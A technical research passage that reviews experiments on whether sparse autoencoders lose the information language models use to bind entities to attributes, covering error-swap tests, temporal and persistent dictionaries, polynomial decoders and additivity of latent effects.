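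A probe's success on the error alone would be weak evidence that the reconstruction lost binding information. Rescaling a vector does not change what a well-fitted linear probe can read from it, so if e = 0.1x, the probe does as well on the error as on the activation, even though the reconstruction keeps nine tenths of the signal. Similarly, if the linear error is Bx and B is invertible, Bx contains all the information in x, and only the nonlinear error obscures it.

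How a probe is trained can also create a false result. In a separate experiment, the AI Safety Camp team used statements by "Bob" or "Alice" about which country a city is in. They trained probes for simple properties, such as who was speaking, and for combinations of two properties. With a common gradient-based optimiser, probes on the error beat probes on the reconstruction, and for the simple properties they even beat probes on the full activation. In further tests on other datasets, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights was consistently more accurate, and probes on the error no longer beat probes on the full activation. The team blamed the optimiser's settings. Error vectors are about half as long as activations, and probes trained with that optimiser are sensitive to vector length.

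Swapping errors tests whether the model uses the information. Take two texts:

- Text A: "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London."
- Text B: "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris."

Both end with "Bob lives in". The experimenter runs the model on text A but replaces the error at each city with the error at the same word in text B:

x_new(Paris) = x̂_A(Paris) + e_B(Paris),

and likewise for London. Matching by word is essential. If one copied errors by position, the error at text B's first city would replace the error at text A's first city. Both have the tag for "first", so the swap would bring over part of a different city and none of the binding. Matched by word, the city stays the same and the binding changes. Both cities need the swap, because changing only one could produce a tie between them, as it did in the toy transformer of *Investigating Relational Composition*. The tokens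 just after the cities may hold binding information too and should be included.

Let L be the model's lead for London over Paris in logits. One measures it on the intact text A (L₀), after swapping only the errors (L_e) and after swapping the whole activations (L₁). The error's share of the effect is

S = (L₀ − L_e) / (L₀ − L₁).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the intact lead is 4 and swapping whole activations reverses it to −4. If a fifth of the tag is in the error, swapping the errors reduces the tag from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the lead is proportional to the tag, it falls to 2.4, so S = (4 − 2.4)/8 = 0.2 and the model still answers "London". Under this assumption, the answer changes only when more than half of the tag is in the error, so counting changed answers would miss a substantial loss.

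Agreement would make a good control. One swaps the error at the subject between "The girl that the assistants hate" and "The girls that the assistants hate" and computes the same share for the verb. The city's identity could be another control, using texts with one person and one city. It is probably a larger component than the tag, though, and an SAE tends to keep a larger share of a large component. The results would mean different things depending on the controls:

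| Error's share for binding | Error's share for the controls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Binding is concentrated in the error |
| High | High | The SAE reconstructs everything poorly |
| Low | Low | The reconstruction has most of the binding |
| Negative | Any | The error corrects an overshoot |

A swap can also do harm by combining a mismatched reconstruction and error, as in Li's experiment. The experimenter should therefore also swap errors between two texts that have the same pairing but different opening sentences, say about the weather. If that reduces the lead as much as the swap between texts A and B does, the reduction is not due to binding. This control serves the same purpose as random errors in splicing.

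The toy transformer would be a good first test of the method because its binding mechanism is known. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that the model keeps full accuracy on reconstructions, so swapping only the errors between matching commas should hardly change its lead.

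## Dictionaries that model context or feature interactions

Changing an SAE's design is another way to find out why it loses information. If standard SAEs lose bindings because they encode each token separately, a dictionary that also uses earlier tokens should recover them. If they lose bindings because the decoder can only add latents together, a decoder that can multiply them should do better. Researchers have built both kinds of dictionary, but nobody appears to have tested either on entity tracking, so this section gives indirect evidence and a guess at what a direct test would show.

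### The independence assumption

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) treats an SAE's training loss as a set of assumptions about probability. Minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty amounts to finding the most probable codes under a prior, which states how likely each code is before one sees the activation. The penalty for a whole text is a sum over its T tokens, so the prior is a product:

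P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

Under this prior, the code at one token is independent of the code at the next, and tokens late in a text need no more active latents than early ones. Real activations violate both assumptions. In Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, activations vary along more dimensions as a text goes on, and the activations at the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance of the current activation. In Gemma-2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain about 22%.

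A standard SAE can reconstruct the tag for the second person at "London" despite its wrong prior, because the activation there already contains the tag. But it has to use an active latent for the tag at every token that has it, even though "Bob" already determines the tag. Later tokens also have more content to represent with the same number of latents. If this is how SAEs lose bindings, the loss should get worse further into a text, even within the length the SAE was trained on.

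### Splitting an activation into predictable and new parts

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which reconstructs each activation as

x̂_t = D(z_p + z_n).

An attention step computes the predictable code z_p, with the current activation as the query and earlier activations as the keys. Its output is a weighted average of codes computed from the earlier tokens. The method then subtracts Dz_p from the activation and encodes the remainder with an ordinary top-k or BatchTopK step, which gives the new code z_n. Only z_n has a limit on its number of active latents.

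In principle, this is the right fix for a tag determined by context. At "London", the attention step could attend to "Bob" and supply the second-person tag without using up an active latent. The tag might still be hard to read, because z_p can have thousands of non-zero entries. But z_p varies along only 20 to 30 effective dimensions, compared with about 400 for z_n, so one could check whether the difference between two binding vectors lies within z_p's dimensions.

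Overall, the method reconstructs activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. It explained 79% of the variance on web text and 73% on simple stories, against 79% and 72% for the SAE. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports that the method adds about a billion parameters and still reconstructs less accurately than the paper's own, much smaller extension at the same budget. An improvement on a small component such as a binding tag might not show up in these totals.

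### Which of the experiments involve binding

*Priors in Time* tests for structure that spans many tokens. In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while SAE codes showed little similarity between tokens in either case. Another experiment compared sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb, with unambiguous versions. The similarities between the codes of a sentence's parts were about the same in both versions for predictable codes but changed a great deal for SAE codes.

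Neither result is strong evidence about binding. A weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly whatever the text, so smoothing alone would make neighbouring tokens look alike and make the code insensitive to a single changed word. The tasks also lack arbitrary pairings. The model has to work out the grammar of "man", which it can do from what it learned in training.

A third experiment comes closer to testing binding. Lubana and colleagues placed nine common words at random on a 3×3 grid and gave Gemma-2 2B a long list of words produced by moving repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one. After reading enough of the list, the model predicts words that are next to the current one on the grid. The model could not have learned in training that "apple" is next to "car" on this grid, so it must infer the link from the text, as it does with Bob and London.

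The researchers then tried to change the model's represented position on the grid by editing the code at the last token. Editing the predictable code worked for four of the nine words, and editing the new code also worked for two of those four. With standard SAEs, essentially no edit worked.

This is in-context structure, but the edit does not test binding because it changes the current location and leaves the links between words alone. That is like changing the question from Alice to Bob. The equivalent of swapping Paris and London would be exchanging two words on the grid while keeping the current word the same. A 500-token walk also visits each word about 55 times on average, whereas a text about Alice and Bob states each fact once. The SAEs' failure is hard to interpret because the edits acted on two principal components of the code. An SAE that spread the location over many latents could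 fail this test and still reconstruct the location well.

The matched splice test would be more informative. One would train a standard SAE and a Temporal Feature Analyzer on the same activations, splice in each reconstruction before the lookup, and compare the retained accuracy R on the two-person prompts, which test binding, and the one-person prompts, which serve as a control. Suppose R for the control were 0.9 with both dictionaries, but R for binding were 0.5 with the standard SAE and 0.9 with the Temporal Feature Analyzer. Encoding tokens separately would then be the cause of the binding loss. If both dictionaries lost the binding, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the small size of the tag.

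A gain would need one more check, because an attention step with so many parameters might compute the pairing itself. The experimenter could erase the tag from the activation at "London" while leaving the activation at "Bob" intact. If the tag reappeared in the reconstruction, the dictionary would be adding binding information that the activation lacked.

### Carrying latents forward

Luo and colleagues use a much simpler form of memory. Each latent j has a running state,

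h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t),

where a_j(t) is its activation at the current token and λ_j, between 0 and 1, is learned. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. A latent with λ_j near 0 responds only to the current token, and one with λ_j near 1 fades slowly.

They motivate the design with an experiment on ordinary SAEs. They added latents that were active some tokens earlier, each multiplied by a fitted weight, to the current reconstruction. This removed part of the reconstruction error on held-out text. The improvement disappeared when the earlier latents came from documents made of unrelated sentences. A standard SAE's error therefore contains some information that earlier tokens could have supplied. That information could be about the text's topic or style, and the experiment does not show whether any of it is binding information.

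A running state could represent which name goes with which city through the relative sizes of the names' states. In "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London", if each word and full stop is one token, Alice is eight tokens before "London" and Bob is three. With a decay of λ = 0.8 per token and equal initial activations, Bob's state at "London" is about three times Alice's, since 0.8³ is 0.51 and 0.8⁸ is 0.17. This would be a graded code, like the order-tracking latent that a plain SAE learned in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*.

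A Persistent SAE carries each latent forward along its own dictionary vector, but the slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found for the current and the previous character lie in almost unrelated directions. A state that kept "patient" pointing the same way would therefore not match the direction that encodes Alice's trait once she became the previous character. If a Persistent SAE failed on entity tracking and Temporal Feature Analysis succeeded, this mismatch would be the likely reason. Luo and colleagues mention entity tracking as a motivation, but the applications they present are predicting a text's subject and detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads.

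*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rewards a designated group of latents for staying similar across neighbouring tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes that the method still learns to reconstruct one token's activation at a time. The reward could help these latents represent a tag that stays constant through Bob's sentence, but it would discourage them from changing between Alice's sentence and Bob's.

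### Products of latents

PolySAE changes the decoder. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the standard encoder and reconstruct the activation from products of latents as well as from the latents themselves:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z).

The columns of A are ordinary dictionary vectors. B gives each pair of latents a vector, and Γ does the same for triples. Storing all these vectors separately would take too many parameters, so the pairs and triples share a small number of directions, and the decoder adds only about 3% to the size of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. In the leading example, the latents for "star" and "coffee" together produce a vector for Starbucks that neither produces alone.

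The main gain is in classifying texts with a single latent, where F1 rose by about 8% on average across four language models. It rose by 11 to 12 points for GPT-2 Small and by 1 to 5 points for Gemma-2 2B. Reconstruction hardly changed, and loss recovered stayed within 0.003 of the standard SAE's in every setting. The products therefore seem to make latents easier to use, but not to recover much of what the standard reconstruction lost.

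Koromilas and colleagues describe some of the products as binding. In one of their examples, a sentence about David Bowie and the word "stars", latents for proving, stars and reputation interact. They also show that the strength of an interaction has almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two latents are active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of a standard SAE's latents. The comparison is uneven, since covariance largely measures how much latents are active together, but the low figure does suggest that the decoder isn't just recording common pairs.

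But an uncommon combination can still be a fixed fact about words. Starbucks means the same company in every text, and the model learned that in training. None of the published examples has two entities whose attributes could be exchanged. The steering experiment adds the ordinary dictionary vectors of two latents, such as those for Canada and oil, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to write "Keystone", so it doesn't test the product terms.

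Any such decoder is also limited because its only input is the code. If the text with Bob in London and the text with Bob in Paris give the same code at some token, the two reconstructions there are identical however the decoder combines the latents. Products help only when the code already has a latent for "London" and another for "second person", and the model stores the two together along a direction that adding the two latents' contributions cannot produce. A dictionary could then keep one latent per entity and one per relation, and use shared products for the combinations. The binding vectors that Feng and Steinhardt measured are additive, so products should contribute little there. They should contribute even less in the toy transformer of *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, which is a good negative control because its addresses are almost exactly sums.

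Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on text classification, next-word loss and steering, but not on entity tracking. If PolySAE raised R for binding in a large model but not for the control task, and removing the product terms eliminated the gain, then a sum-only decoder was losing bindings that the model stores by multiplication. If PolySAE did not raise R for binding, the model's binding might be additive, or the encoder might have dropped the tag. A probe on the code z would distinguish these two cases.

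*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) makes each latent a quadratic function of the activation. These autoencoders reconstruct language-model activations more accurately and are meant to capture features that curve through several dimensions. Quadratic latents might suit an ordering index, though this too is untested. A quadratic function can peak at the third item, whereas a ReLU latent is active for everything on one side of a boundary.

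### Whether the effects of latents add up

Even when a reconstruction adds up its latents, their effects on the model's answer need not add up, because later layers are nonlinear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far they do. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token and ran the model with random subsets of them removed. Everything else in the activation stayed fixed, including the reconstruction error. They fitted a model that gives each latent a single effect and adds the effects up, and tested it on subsets it had not seen. The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that the additive model leaves unexplained:

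SAR₁ = (squared error of the best additive model) / (variance of the behaviour across subsets).

Across three language models and six behaviours, adding up the effects of single latents explained more than 90% of the variation, with a median unexplained share (SAR₁) between 0.015 and 0.082. Replacing the SAE's directions with random rotations within the same subspace raised SAR₁, for example from 0.022 to 0.120 for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Adding a term for every pair of latents raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996. The gain was larger, from 0.587 to 0.779, for steering Llama-3.1 8B with 16 latents at different layers on a set of exam questions.

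The behaviour closest to binding is indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. At the main layers it was no less additive than the other behaviours, but those layers are fairly late, and the lookup may be over by then. At the earliest layers tested, SAR₁ for this task was 0.13 to 0.23. Part of the difference between layers is unrelated to the SAE, because the random rotations also usually became more additive with depth.

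Non-additive effects would make a binding spread over several latents easy to miss if the latents were tested one at a time. Take the earlier example in which a tag of size 1 gives "London" a score of 5 against 0 for "Paris", and suppose ten latents each supply a tenth of the tag. Removing one lowers the score to 4.5, and the attention on "London" falls from 99.3% to 98.9%. Ten such losses add up to about 4 points, but removing all ten latents at once lowers the attention by 49 points, because the two scores are then tied.

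In this example SAR₁ is about 0.14, so an additive model fitted to random subsets would still explain 86% of the variation. It would give each latent an effect of about 4 points, roughly nine times the effect measured by removing that latent alone. Removing random subsets is therefore a better way to look for a distributed binding than removing single latents, even if one ignores interactions.

The strongest interaction in binding is between tokens, so a test that removes latents at one token cannot detect it. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, swapping the binding vectors at only the attributes or only the entities reversed the model's answers, and swapping both restored them. An additive model of the two swaps would explain almost none of the variation, because each swap's effect depends entirely on whether the other is made.

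A version of this experiment for binding would remove latents at the names and the cities together, before the lookup. With 16 latents at each of four tokens, the pairwise model has 2,081 coefficients instead of 137, so it would need far more than the 256 subsets that Ma, Mei and Sala used for fitting. The rotations would help show whether an interaction came from the SAE or from the model. If SAR₁ were high for the SAE's latents and for every other choice of directions in the same subspace, the interaction would come from the model's matching of tags. If some other directions gave a much lower value, the SAE would have split the binding badly. Random rotations are a weak comparison, and the order and word-identity subspaces that Lee and colleagues found with labelled data would be a better one. The reconstruction error stays in place throughout, so the experiment would still need a separate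 splice to show what the SAE had lost.
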